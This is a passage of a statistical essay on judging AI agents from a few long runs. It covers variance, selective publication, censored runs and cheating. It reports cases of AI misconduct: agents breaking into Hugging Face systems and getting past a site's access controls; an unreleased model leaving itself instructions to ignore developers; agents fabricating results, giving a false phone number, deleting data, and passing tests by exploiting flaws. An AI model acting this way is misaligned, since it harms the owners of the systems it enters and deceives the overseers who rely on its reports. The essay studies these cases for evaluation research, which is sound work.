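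Keeping the world the same in every run makes the agents' own inconsistency easier to see, but it also means the results come from a single world. The rule-based program's result varied by only 1.1% across three seeds, which suggests that random differences between worlds matter little to a sensible fixed strategy. An agent that keeps running out of stock might be more sensitive to them. Shi and colleagues say future work should test their findings across varied conditions.

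Shi and colleagues also looked for the causes of failure in individual runs. In one Kimi run, the agent tried 49 restocking transfers on day 170, and all failed because the warehouse didn't have enough of the requested products. In a GLM run, the agent asked for four units of a product when only three were left, corrected itself, and made the same requests again five days later. They caution that these cases don't show how common such mistakes are.

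### Three runs barely measure the spread

Three runs can give a reasonable idea of an agent's average if they agree closely. They give a very poor idea of how much its runs vary. If results follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation after n runs is

s × √((n − 1)/b) to s × √((n − 1)/a)

where s is the observed standard deviation, and a and b are the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For three runs, a is 0.0506 and b is 7.378. The true standard deviation could therefore be anywhere from 0.52 to 6.3 times the observed one. More runs narrow the interval slowly:

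| Runs | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the observed one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 |

Sonnet's measured relative spread is 11%, but the true value could be anywhere from 6% to 69%. Kimi's is 46% but could be as low as 24%, so the two models' runs might have the same relative spread.

The difference between these spreads is about what chance would produce. If all five models had the same true relative spread, the largest spread observed with three runs each would still be at least 4.1 times the smallest, as it was here, about 44% of the time. Kimi may well be the most erratic of the five, but this experiment is very weak evidence for it. The evidence that Sonnet is worse than the rule-based program is much stronger, because the gap between them is more than nine times the observed standard deviation.

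### Whether variation grows with task length

If runs differ more on longer tasks, a few long runs would be even less reliable than the same number of short ones. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called HORIZON to study how agents break down as tasks get longer. They measured length by the number of subtasks combined, not by hours of human work. In one part, GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet had to plan the movements of two simulated robot arms that handle coloured cubes. At each of four lengths, each model attempted the same set of tasks three times.

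| Length | GPT-5-mini: success | Expected from chance | Claude 4 Sonnet: success | Expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 93% ± 6 | ± 9 | 96% ± 6 | ± 6 |
| Second | 41% ± 17 | ± 16 | 26% ± 6 | ± 15 |
| Third | 26% ± 23 | ± 15 | 11% ± 11 | ± 10 |
| Longest | 7% ± 6 | ± 9 | 4% ± 6 | ± 6 |

The ± figures beside the success rates are standard deviations across the three runs. Wang and colleagues note that they are largest at intermediate lengths, which is clear for GPT-5-mini and less clear for Claude. This pattern can arise without any special instability in the agents, because when an agent passes a fraction p of tasks, the variance of each pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p). That variance is largest when p is 50% and close to zero when the agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

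The columns for chance show the spread that this formula predicts, assuming nine equally hard tasks per run, a number that fits all the published rates. Most of the observed figures are close to the prediction, and with only three runs the exceptions mean little. Run-to-run variation in this experiment seems to depend on how close the agent's success rate is to 50%, and length seems to matter only because it changes that rate.

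Khanal and colleagues proposed a direct measure of how variance grows with task length. Their "variance amplification factor" is the variance of success across long tasks divided by the variance across short ones. They gave 396 tasks to ten open models, with three repeats per task. Their results compare tasks that take people more than 30 minutes with shorter ones. They expected the factor to be far above 1 for every model. It was between 2.4 and 2.6 for the four strongest models but 1.26 or less for the other six, with a low of 0.26 for Llama 3.1 8B.

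Khanal and colleagues' theoretical argument assumes that every step of a task has the same chance of failing, ε, independently of the others. An agent then completes a task of T steps with probability (1 − ε)^T. If ε is 1%, its chance of success falls to one half at 69 steps. Pass-or-fail results vary most when the chance of success is one half, so even under this assumption the variance rises only until about that length and then falls. They think one error tends to lead to another in practice, which would make the chance of success fall faster.

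The measured factors add little information beyond the success rates. MiniMax M2.5 passed 94% of runs on the shorter tasks and 83% on the longer ones. Putting those rates into p(1 − p) gives a factor of 2.4, compared with the published 2.6. For Qwen3 32B, the same calculation gives 1.26, exactly the published figure.

Khanal and colleagues calculate the variance across tasks, so the factor doesn't isolate run-to-run variation either, although they sometimes describe it that way. A model that always passes half of the tasks and always fails the other half has a large variance, even though repeating a task never changes its result. They also advise choosing models with both a high factor and a high success rate on long tasks. This seems wrong, because a model that passed 95% of tasks at both lengths would have a factor of only 1 but outperform MiniMax at both.

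### Variation within tasks and between tasks

Someone planning an experiment needs to know how often repeated runs at one task agree. METR's results for GPT-5 allow a rough estimate: the model always passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose that it had a 50% chance of passing each task in the mixed third. Its overall success rate is then 50%, and the variance of a single result is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Part of that variance comes from differences between tasks. Two thirds of the tasks have success rates of 0 or 1, which are 0.5 away from the average, so the variance between tasks is ⅔ × 0.5², or about 0.17. The within-task correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

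ρ = 0.167 / 0.25 = 0.67

A correlation of 1 means that repeated runs of the same task always agree, and a correlation of 0 means that they agree no more often than runs of different tasks.

For estimating an agent's success rate at tasks of a given length, m runs at one task carry as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

runs at separate tasks. With ρ at 0.67, six runs at one task count as only 1.4 separate tasks. No number of repeats can ever count as more than 1/ρ, or 1.5.

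The correlation of 0.67 is a rough estimate. An agent that passes a task six times out of six doesn't necessarily have a 100% chance of passing it, and the tasks with mixed results won't all have a pass rate of exactly 50%. These details make little difference, since a smooth spread of success rates that produces the same thirds gives a correlation of about 0.7. A different model or set of tasks could change the correlation more. Khanal and colleagues cite results from τ-bench, a test that includes simulated retail work, where GPT-4o passed 61% of single attempts and passed all eight attempts at 25% of tasks. If the runs had been independent, it would have passed all eight only 2% of the time. Under a similar smooth spread, those figures imply a correlation of about 0.4. Three runs at one task would then count as 1.6 separate tasks, compared with 1.3 at a correlation of 0.67.

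### Dividing a budget between tasks and repeats

Suppose there is enough money for 18 long runs. With a correlation of 0.67 and a success rate near 50%, the ways of dividing them compare as follows:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Equivalent number of separate tasks | Standard error of the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1 | 18 | 12 points |
| 9 | 2 | 10.8 | 15 points |
| 6 | 3 | 7.7 | 18 points |
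| 3 | 6 | 4.2 | 25 points |
| 1 | 18 | 1.5 | 41 points |

Three runs at each of six tasks give less than half as much information as one run at each of 18 tasks, so an exact interval that treated all 18 runs as independent would be much too narrow. The same problem affects MirrorCode's leaderboard, where each model has three attempts at each of 30 tasks. If the correlation between runs of the same task is also 0.67 there, a model's 90 runs give about as much information as one run at each of 39 separate tasks. The true number is probably lower, because the 30 tasks are 15 programs, each in two languages.

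So if suitable tasks already exist, it is best to run each one once and repeat only when the tasks run out. But good long tasks are scarce, and creating one can cost far more than running it. If a new task costs C and each run costs c, the number of runs per task that gives the most information for the money is

m = √((C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

Timing four people on a month-long task would cost about $32,000, by the earlier calculation. At $2,600 per run, the cost of MirrorCode's longest run, the formula gives an optimum of about 2.5 runs per task. A budget of $400,000 would pay for 11 such tasks with one run each, or 10 tasks with three runs each, which would be as informative as nearly 13 tasks with one run each. If a run cost only $251, as the successful gotree run did, the optimum would be eight. METR's practice of running each task six times therefore makes sense, even though it looks wasteful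 if one ignores the cost of timing people.

Repeated runs are also more useful when comparing two models on the same tasks, because much of the variation between tasks then cancels out. In the extreme case where task difficulty varies in the same way for both models, three runs on each of six tasks would be as good as one run on each of 18.

Finally, some claims are about one particular task. If an agent fails to rebuild a program, a few more attempts can show whether it always fails or was just unlucky. Three runs are few for this, because an agent with a 50% chance of success would fail all three one time in eight. With six runs, that falls to one in 64. A user who plans to retry until the agent succeeds needs this information, and testing the agent on other programs won't provide it.

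## Allowing for runs that were not published

The calculations so far assume that we know about every run, but with long tasks, people usually hear only about the runs that somebody chose to write up. A developer can attract customers and investors by showing an agent that completes weeks of work, and has little to gain from describing failed attempts. Breakdowns reach the public because they make funny or alarming stories, and because safety researchers use them as warnings. Hardly anybody writes about an agent that did a mediocre job of a dull task, although such runs may be the most common.

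### The best of many attempts

If an agent has a probability p of completing a task, N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

An agent with a 5% success rate has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and an agent with a 50% success rate is almost certain to. Suppose a developer makes 20 attempts and announces any success without mentioning the failures. The announcement then favours a 50% success rate over a 5% one by a factor of 1/0.64, or about 1.6. If the developer had made only one attempt, a success would favour the 50% rate by a factor of 10.

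| Attempts | Chance of a success to announce, at 5% | Chance at 50% | Factor by which the announcement favours 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| 3 | 14% | 88% | 6.1 |
| 5 | 23% | 97% | 4.3 |
| 10 | 40% | 99.9% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 64% | nearly 100% | 1.6 |
| 50 | 92% | nearly 100% | 1.1 |

The full record can reverse the conclusion. If the developer revealed that exactly one of the 20 attempts had succeeded, the result would favour the 5% rate by a factor of about 20,000.

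The same arithmetic applies to failures. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time will fail at least once in 64% of batches of 20, so a critic who runs it 20 times will probably have a failure to publish. Getting at least one failure in 20 runs is only 1.6 times as likely at a 50% success rate as at 95%, whereas a failure in a single attempt is 10 times as likely.

### When the number of attempts is unknown

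Usually nobody outside the developer knows N, the number of attempts. One approach is to give each plausible value a probability. Suppose 1, 5 and 20 attempts seem equally likely. The average chance of at least one success is then 31% for an agent with a 5% success rate and 82% for one with a 50% rate, so an announced success is about 2.7 times as likely if the agent has the higher rate.

Another approach is to work out how many hidden attempts would make the evidence weak, and then ask whether anyone would have paid for them. Eight attempts bring the factor just below 3. They would cost about $21,000 at $2,600 each, the price of MirrorCode's longest run, but only about $2,000 at $251 each, the price of the gotree run. A developer might spend $2,000 without thinking it worth mentioning, so hidden attempts are a greater concern for cheap successes than for expensive ones.

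N should also include other people's attempts if their successes would have reached the same audience. If a thousand programmers each give an agent one huge project and one of them posts a success, that programmer can honestly report a single attempt, but the reader has seen the best of a thousand.

When there is no way to estimate N, it seems best to treat a lone success as evidence that the success rate isn't close to zero, and to draw no conclusion about how far above zero it is.

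### Published breakdowns and misbehaviour

Backlund and Petersson published the overall results of Vending-Bench as well as its dramatic transcripts, which makes the transcripts easy to put in context. The run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to report its daily fee to the FBI was the shortest of that model's five. They also printed an excerpt from its best run, in which the agent tracked its daily sales and worked out that it sold more at weekends. Nine models did five runs each, so there were 45 chances of a memorable breakdown. Even if agents had broken down in only 5% of runs, the chance of at least one breakdown would have been 90%. The overall results show that breakdowns were much more common than that, which readers could not have inferred from the FBI transcript alone.

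OpenAI's published cases of misbehaving agents are much harder to interpret. The company began disclosing them on a dedicated page after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counts 19 cases by mid-October. In one, a website blocked an agent's request for data on hospital beds, and the agent got around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of records.

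To calculate a rate of misbehaviour from these cases, we would need to know how many runs they came from. Nineteen cases in 10,000 runs would be about one in 500, while nineteen in 10 million would be about one in 500,000. *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the cases don't reflect how often its models misbehave. In one case, OpenAI found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had left itself instructions, such as to ignore developers' messages (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). An OpenAI researcher called this relatively infrequent, but that is hard to judge without knowing how many summaries OpenAI searched.

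The dates of the known cases also don't show when misbehaviour peaked. Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, but the number known from any month depends on how hard OpenAI has looked. All four cases that OpenAI added in October had happened in June, and it learned of three of them only in August or September. The totals for recent months may therefore still rise.

OpenAI hasn't always published what it knew. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German software wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Its new framework lets any employee flag a case and sets a six-business-day deadline for publishing straightforward ones. This should reduce delays, but Forlini points out in *In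 transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) that the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI can still keep cases to itself.

Collecting incidents from several companies doesn't solve the problem. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44, of which 24 came from public documents. Of those, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the long reports it publishes with its models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may simply have published more detail, so these counts aren't evidence that its agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. Another 18 incidents came from METR's own evaluations, where its staff picked the most interesting of over 100 solutions they judged to be cheating. METR adds that it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept quiet.

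Palisade Research's *Misalignment Bounty*, a competition for examples of agents pursuing unintended goals, received 295 submissions and gave awards to nine. It released the submissions as a dataset, so readers can check how unusual the winners were among them. But 9 in 295 isn't a rate of misbehaviour, because a competitor could have run an agent many times to get one good example.

### A headline success

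In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes having 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions costing $20,000 in total, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux operating system's kernel for three kinds of processor.

All 2,000 sessions contributed to one compiler, so they count as one attempt. The relevant N is the number of projects of this size that Anthropic's staff tried and would have announced if they had worked. Twenty such projects would cost $400,000. Anthropic could afford that, but the price makes many hidden failures less likely than they would be for a $251 run. The compiler is strong evidence that agents can do some very large programming jobs, but only weak evidence of how likely they are to succeed at the next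 one.

### What choosing the best is worth on Chatbot Arena

The effect of choosing among private attempts is easiest to measure on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The Arena's rules let companies withhold the scores of variants they didn't release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants shortly before releasing Llama 4. Several of these researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

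To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, replied that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is correct, but noise is why choosing the best score is misleading. The copies' 95% intervals extended about 21 points each way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high on average. Arena's own estimate is smaller, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, because more votes mean less noise. Arena also argues that some of the benefit of testing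 variants is real, since a company that picks the best of several different models may well release a better one.

Arena still allows companies to test several variants in private and withdraw them. But its current policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, treats the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it finishes the test and publishes the score. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including that Arena permanently publish every private score.

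Fresh votes remove the bias because nobody selected them for being favourable, and a fresh run does the same for a long task. Suppose a developer announces a success that was the best of 20 attempts. This favours a 50% success rate over a 5% one by a factor of only 1.6. If the developer then promises to publish one more run whatever happens, and it succeeds, that run multiplies the factor by the full 10, to about 16. Doing one more run is much easier than reconstructing a history of attempts that nobody recorded.

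### Other ways to select a result

People can also select a result through their choice of task. Suppose there is a fixed 5% of week-long tasks that an agent always completes, and it never completes the others. Twenty attempts at one randomly chosen task have a 5% chance of producing at least one success, because repeating the task changes nothing. One attempt at each of 20 randomly chosen tasks has a 64% chance. A developer who knows in advance which tasks suit the agent needs one attempt, and can truthfully report a success rate of 100%. The number of attempts doesn't reveal this kind of selection, so readers also need to know how the developer chose the task.

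Whoever publishes a run may also have selected the model. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, an experimental version of Llama 4 reached second place on the Arena, but the version Meta released lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one users had voted on. Meta had labelled the first version as experimental, but many users assumed they would get the same one. A success with a special version of a model, or with a scaffold nobody else can use, is evidence only about that combination of model and scaffold.

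Stopping as soon as the desired result appears also distorts the observed success rate. If a developer keeps trying until the first success, an agent with a true rate of 5% will have an observed rate of about 16% on average, because some lucky sequences end after one or two attempts. Stopping this way does little harm if the developer reports every attempt and the stopping rule. For any two success rates being compared, four failures followed by a success give the same likelihood ratio whether the developer planned to make five attempts or to stop at the first success.

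Human help can turn a failed run into a successful one without adding to the number of attempts. Suppose a task has ten points, and at each the agent has a 20% chance of getting stuck in a way it can't recover from alone. Without help, it completes the task 11% of the time. If a person can rescue it once, its success rate rises to 38%. Reporting the success but not the rescue makes the agent look more than three times as reliable as it is.

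### METR's publication rule

METR avoids much of this because its rule for publishing doesn't depend on whether the result is impressive. It publishes an estimate of a model's horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. All the runs count towards the horizon, including the failures, and METR makes the raw data available.

The rule still leaves some room for judgement. METR has to decide which estimates it can stand behind, and it might check a surprising one more than an expected one. It also chooses which models to test, and gives priority to evaluations that inform assessments of the risks from autonomous AI, but sometimes tests a model out of curiosity. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. After its May 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the models that still had no horizon. Opus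 4.7 was the model that rebuilt gotree, so at that time nobody could compare that rebuild, its best-known success, with a METR horizon.

Readers also introduce selection when they follow only the best horizon on the chart. Suppose four models are equally good and each estimate is within a factor of two of the true value 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the highest of the four estimates will typically be about 40% too high. The real effect is smaller because the estimates share some of their errors, but a new record is still more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate.

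### When an existence proof needs no denominator

Someone who announces a success may reply that it is an existence proof. If an agent has completed a month-long task, then agents can complete month-long tasks, even if a thousand earlier attempts failed.

A single successful run is enough to refute the claim that no agent can do something. It is also enough to answer some questions about risk. If an attacker can retry easily and needs to succeed only once, a 5% success rate may be nearly as dangerous as a 50% one.

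But the success has to be genuine, and we can be less sure of that when there were many attempts. If an agent has a 2% chance on each run of passing by exploiting a flaw in the test, 50 runs have a 64% chance of producing at least one false success. A single pass from a large batch therefore needs careful checking before we use it to refute a claimed ceiling.

A published success shows that an agent can do a task, even if failed runs went unpublished. But the unpublished runs matter for claims about reliability, 50% or 80% horizons, comparisons between models, and cost. At $2,600 a run, an agent that succeeds 5% of the time costs $52,000 per success on average, and one that succeeds 50% of the time costs $5,200. The first might be more expensive than hiring a person for the same job. A published failure shows only that the agent doesn't always succeed.

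### The case for studying one long run

Some researchers deliberately publish detailed accounts of a single long task. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) defend this practice in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, arguing that a large sample is needed to measure an agent's average performance, but not to find out the most it can do. Benchmarks also favour tasks that a program can score, and an agent may fail them because of an incidental obstacle such as a CAPTCHA. In a single run, a person can remove the obstacle and read the logs closely enough to see what the agent did.

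In their first experiment, part of a project called CRUX, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They did two dry runs, which stopped before submission, fixed the faults they found, and then did one full run. The agent succeeded, with five human interventions. They attribute four of these to Apple's rules or a software crash, and one to the agent, which had lost track of its login details. The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on development and submission. The logs also showed that the agent had given Apple a made-up phone number, which a score of "pass" would not have shown.

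The experiment is good evidence that an agent can handle this process with a little help. Four weeks before publishing, the researchers warned Apple about a possible flood of automated submissions. The experiment isn't evidence about week-long tasks, because the agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes and spent the rest of the ten-day run waiting for Apple. It also doesn't establish reliability, since the exact 95% interval for one success in one attempt runs from 2.5% to 100%.

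Kapoor and colleagues accept most of these limits. They say these evaluations can't cleanly rank models, because runs of the same model may differ more than the models themselves do, and that a single success may reveal little about a typical attempt. Their defence is persuasive as long as people use these studies to find out what is possible. A regular series would be more informative than isolated cases, and Princeton University reports that CRUX plans a new experiment every one to two months. If the researchers name each task in advance and publish every outcome, readers will at least know how many tasks the successes came from.

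### What to report about a few long runs

Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators define the ability they are testing, record interventions, release logs, monitor the agent during the run, do dry runs and report the cost. They found that almost every published evaluation of this kind lacked a clear definition, documented interventions, public logs or a joint account of cost and capability. None of their six recommendations requires the number of attempts, although elsewhere they suggest reporting the success rate per dollar where possible. To make a handful of runs usable as evidence about limits, a developer or evaluator should report at least:

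- Every attempt, including abandoned runs and dry runs, with the model and scaffold used in each and how they chose the task.
- The stopping rule, and whether they fixed it before seeing any results.
- The budget for each run in money, tokens and time, and whether anyone extended it for runs that looked promising.
- Each human intervention, with what the agent was stuck on and what the person did.
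- The scoring method and pass mark, with any checks for cheating and any scores that they changed afterwards.
- The full logs, so that other people can check the account.

Most of this takes very little effort compared with a long run, if somebody keeps records from the start. Logs are the hardest item to share, because they may contain private data or reveal security flaws. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) separates what belongs in an incident report from what developers should keep and give to investigators on request. The same arrangement could work for long runs, with an outside evaluator reading the private logs and confirming the number of attempts.

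## Ruling out other explanations before calling it a limit

An agent can fail a long task for reasons other than a lack of ability. It may run out of money or time, have poor tools, or get a task that nobody could finish, or the scorer may reject a good solution. Scorers also pass some runs that should fail. With only three or five runs, one misjudged run can reverse the conclusion, and checking for these problems usually costs far less than another long run.

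### Budgets and cut-off runs

A budget that is generous for an hour's work can be far too small for a month's. According to Rein, many software benchmarks allow at most $10 per task. For a 160-hour task, that is about 6 cents an hour. If an agent fails on that budget, we learn only that it can't do the task for $10.

The first thing to check is whether the score was still rising when the run stopped. In MirrorCode, no agent given a billion tokens rebuilt Pkl, a language for writing configuration files, but scores on that task rose with the token budget. It would be premature to call this failure a limit on what agents can do. MirrorCode's public leaderboard now allows 10 billion tokens per attempt.

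A rising score doesn't guarantee that a bigger budget would be enough, though. Suppose an agent with a billion tokens passes 90% of a program's 2,000 tests, leaving 200 failures. If each doubling of the budget removes nine tenths of the remaining failures, the agent will pass every test with 8 billion tokens. If each doubling removes only half, it will need 256 billion. A run with 2 billion tokens would help tell these cases apart, since it should leave about 20 failures in the first and 100 in the second. Even then, the projected budget could be too small if the last few tests are the hardest.

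Time limits can also cut a run short. The leaderboard stops each attempt after 7 days, so it would have stopped MirrorCode's 19-day run little more than a third of the way through.

When a run hits a limit, we learn that the agent needed more than that budget, if it would have succeeded at all. Survival analysis treats the run as an incomplete observation, as it does a person's abandoned attempt. Each time a run succeeds, we multiply our estimate of the chance of not yet having succeeded by 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of runs still going just before that success.

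For example, suppose an agent makes eight attempts with a limit of a billion tokens. One succeeds at 200 million tokens, and a server fault ends two others at 300 million. Two more succeed, at 600 million and 900 million, and the last three reach the limit. If every run that didn't succeed counts as a failure, the success rate is 3 in 8, or 38%. But eight runs were going before the first success, five before the second and four before the third, so the chance of not succeeding within a billion tokens is

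7/8 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.525

and the estimated success rate is about 48%. This gives no estimate for 2 billion tokens, because no run went that far.

Treating a stopped run as incomplete works only if the reason for stopping had nothing to do with how well the run was going. A server fault usually meets that condition. If the operator stops runs that look hopeless, treating them as incomplete makes the agent look better than it is. A run in which the agent submits a wrong answer counts as a failure, not as incomplete.

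Many agents that run out of budget are stuck, and a larger budget wouldn't help them. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, in which people had marked the agent's first mistake. After that mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the error. One wrong step made the next about 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. These runs averaged between 10 and 33 steps, depending on the benchmark, so the rates may differ for week-long work. But if an agent spends the second half of its budget repeating a command that doesn't work, it is reasonable to count the run as a failure. It is best to write down this rule before seeing any results.

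### Scaffolds and feedback

Critics of METR's chart have argued that METR's scaffold holds agents back, because many programmers get better results from the AI companies' own products. METR tested Claude Code and Codex, the coding scaffolds sold by Anthropic and OpenAI, and found no significant difference from its own. A poor scaffold therefore probably doesn't explain the horizons on the chart.

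However, METR's margins of error are wide enough to allow for a moderate difference, and its tasks took people at most 30 hours. Memory and the division of work among agents probably matter more in a project that lasts several weeks, such as Carlini's compiler, which 16 agents wrote. Cotra reports that people have started experimenting aggressively with scaffolds that manage teams of agents. If a single agent fails a month-long task, it is worth trying a team before concluding that agents can't do it.

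Rahman and colleagues found that recovery from a mistake depended on the task and its feedback, not on the scaffold. Coding agents often missed their own errors but recovered because the environment exposed those errors. Agents operating a computer tended to notice that something was wrong but stayed stuck because they lacked such feedback. After a failed long run, we should ask whether a person doing the same job would have had information that the agent didn't, such as a colleague's comments on a first draft. If so, we can directly test whether that explains the failure by giving the agent the information and running it again.

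Choosing among several attempts can also raise an agent's success rate. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to rate runs and kept the agent's highest-rated attempt at each task. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, but by only 2 to 3 percentage points on two other benchmarks. The Terminal-Bench gain doubles the odds of success. If the odds doubled at every task length, the 50% horizon would double with a β of 1 and more than triple with a β of 0.6. But making several attempts costs more, so a fair comparison would give the ordinary agent the same total budget.

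### Broken tasks and wrong scores

To check that a task is possible, an evaluator can run a known solution through the scorer, or ask a person to do the task with exactly the information the agent had. If another agent has completed the task without cheating, that also shows it is possible. Rein says MirrorCode's tasks are fair because the agent has enough information to solve them.

Faulty tasks are common enough to matter. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it removed 15 of the 170 existing tasks, or about 9%. Suppose 9% of a set of tasks are impossible and an agent has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any of the others. If it fails a task in all three attempts, that task is more than 90% likely to be impossible. If its chance on the others is only 50%, the probability falls to 44%. Both figures are too high in practice because some sound tasks are also beyond the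 agent, so they justify inspecting the task but not discarding it.

One fault can also affect several tasks. METR (2026) describes its suite as about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks each. If most of an agent's failures are in one family, a mistake in the shared instructions could have caused them all.

In a small sample, a single scoring error can reverse the conclusion. Suppose an agent's success rate on month-long tasks is either 5% or 50%, and it fails three independent runs. The failures favour the 5% rate by a factor of 6.9. But if the scorer rejected a correct solution in one of those runs, the corrected results favour the 50% rate by a factor of 2.8.

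### False successes

Some runs pass only because the agent cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test. The more often an agent cheats, the weaker a single pass is as evidence that it can do the task.

Suppose an agent cheats in a fraction c of its runs at a month-long task, and the scorer passes every one. If the agent can't do the task honestly, its recorded success rate is c. If it succeeds in half of its honest runs, its recorded rate is c + 0.5(1 − c). One recorded success therefore favours real ability by a factor of

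(c + 0.5(1 − c)) / c

The factor is about 50 if the agent cheats in 1% of its runs, but only 1.3 if it cheats in 60%. Evaluators who catch some of the cheating can put more weight on the remaining successes. But a single success by a model that cheats often is almost no evidence until someone has read the log.

Logs can also reveal problems in runs that passed. In one, Rahman and colleagues found that the agent had run out of disk space and deleted the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks. In another, the agent had made up a result without doing the calculation. The made-up result isn't a success. The agent that deleted the experiment did complete its task, so its run is evidence of ability, but the deletion is a reason not to trust it with more work.

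Reading logs is slow, but AI models aren't yet a good substitute for people. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in each run. The best success rates were 26.8% in software engineering and 32.3% in computer use, and accuracy fell as runs got longer. The models were better at judging whether a run had failed, but each either flagged too many good runs or missed real failures. If an argument depends on one run, it is worth having two people read the log independently.

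### A ceiling in the test

When agents pass nearly every task in a test, the next model's score can't rise much, however capable it is. On a chart, progress then appears to have stopped.

The original METR suite had this problem. METR (2026) said in a February progress report that most of the tasks behind its original horizons took people 8 hours or less. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had too few tasks that the model failed. Cotra counts 19 software-engineering tasks that METR estimated at more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of those reliably.

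Results like these can't distinguish between long horizons. Suppose all 19 tasks took 20 hours and the agent attempted each once. With a β of 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of 66 hours would complete about 13 on average, and one with a horizon of 200 hours would complete about 15. Whether we think an agent can handle a month's work would depend on the results of two or three tasks.

Results on the longest tasks help show whether a ceiling comes from the test or from the agents. If successive models pass nearly all of these tasks and their scores bunch together, the test is too easy. If the models keep failing them while improving on shorter ones, the limit may be in the agents. Scores can also level off at, say, 95% because the remaining tasks are faulty. In that case, every model will tend to fail the same few tasks.

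Adding harder tasks solves the problem only for a while. METR helped Epoch AI build MirrorCode, but agents had partly saturated it before it was finished. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's original chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. METR had run out of suitable tasks, but somebody who saw no new records on the chart that summer might have concluded that progress had stopped.

Forecasts went out of date just as fast. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because growth seemed to be speeding up. Seven weeks later, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, she expected more than 100 hours on tasks like METR's and doubted that METR could create tasks long enough to measure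 it. Agents had only a few weeks to improve in that time, but that was enough to make a claimed ceiling of 24 hours seem rash when it would have seemed cautious in January.

Measuring tasks in human hours can create an apparent slowdown. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that we can't say whether AI is "hitting the wall" or "improving exponentially" without a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as a degree is for temperature. Lewis thinks no measure of AI capability has this property. If tasks become much harder for agents beyond 30 hours, steady improvement will look like a slowdown when measured in hours. If they become only slightly harder, the same improvement will look like an acceleration.

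Cotra gives a reason to expect difficulty to rise slowly once tasks are very long. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, but a month-long project splits fairly well, and software projects that take years are mostly collections of shorter jobs. In the extreme case, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents planning and others doing the parts. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Still, a ceiling at six months would be odd for agents that could do two-month tasks, since they could plan the project and then do the parts.

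### How long a slowdown could stay hidden

The same wide intervals make it hard to tell whether progress has slowed. If the doubling time of the horizon rises from d₁ to d₂ months, the old trend will be ahead of the real horizon by a factor of k after

t = log₂ k / (1/d₁ − 1/d₂)

months. METR's error bars for one model usually extend about a factor of 2 each way. For Opus 4.6, the upper end was 5.5 times the estimate. Starting from a doubling time of 3.6 months, the old trend would stay inside such intervals for this long:

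| New doubling time | Interval extending to 2 times the estimate | Interval extending to 5.5 times the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 13 months | 32 months |
| 7.2 months | 7 months | 18 months |
| 12 months | 5 months | 13 months |
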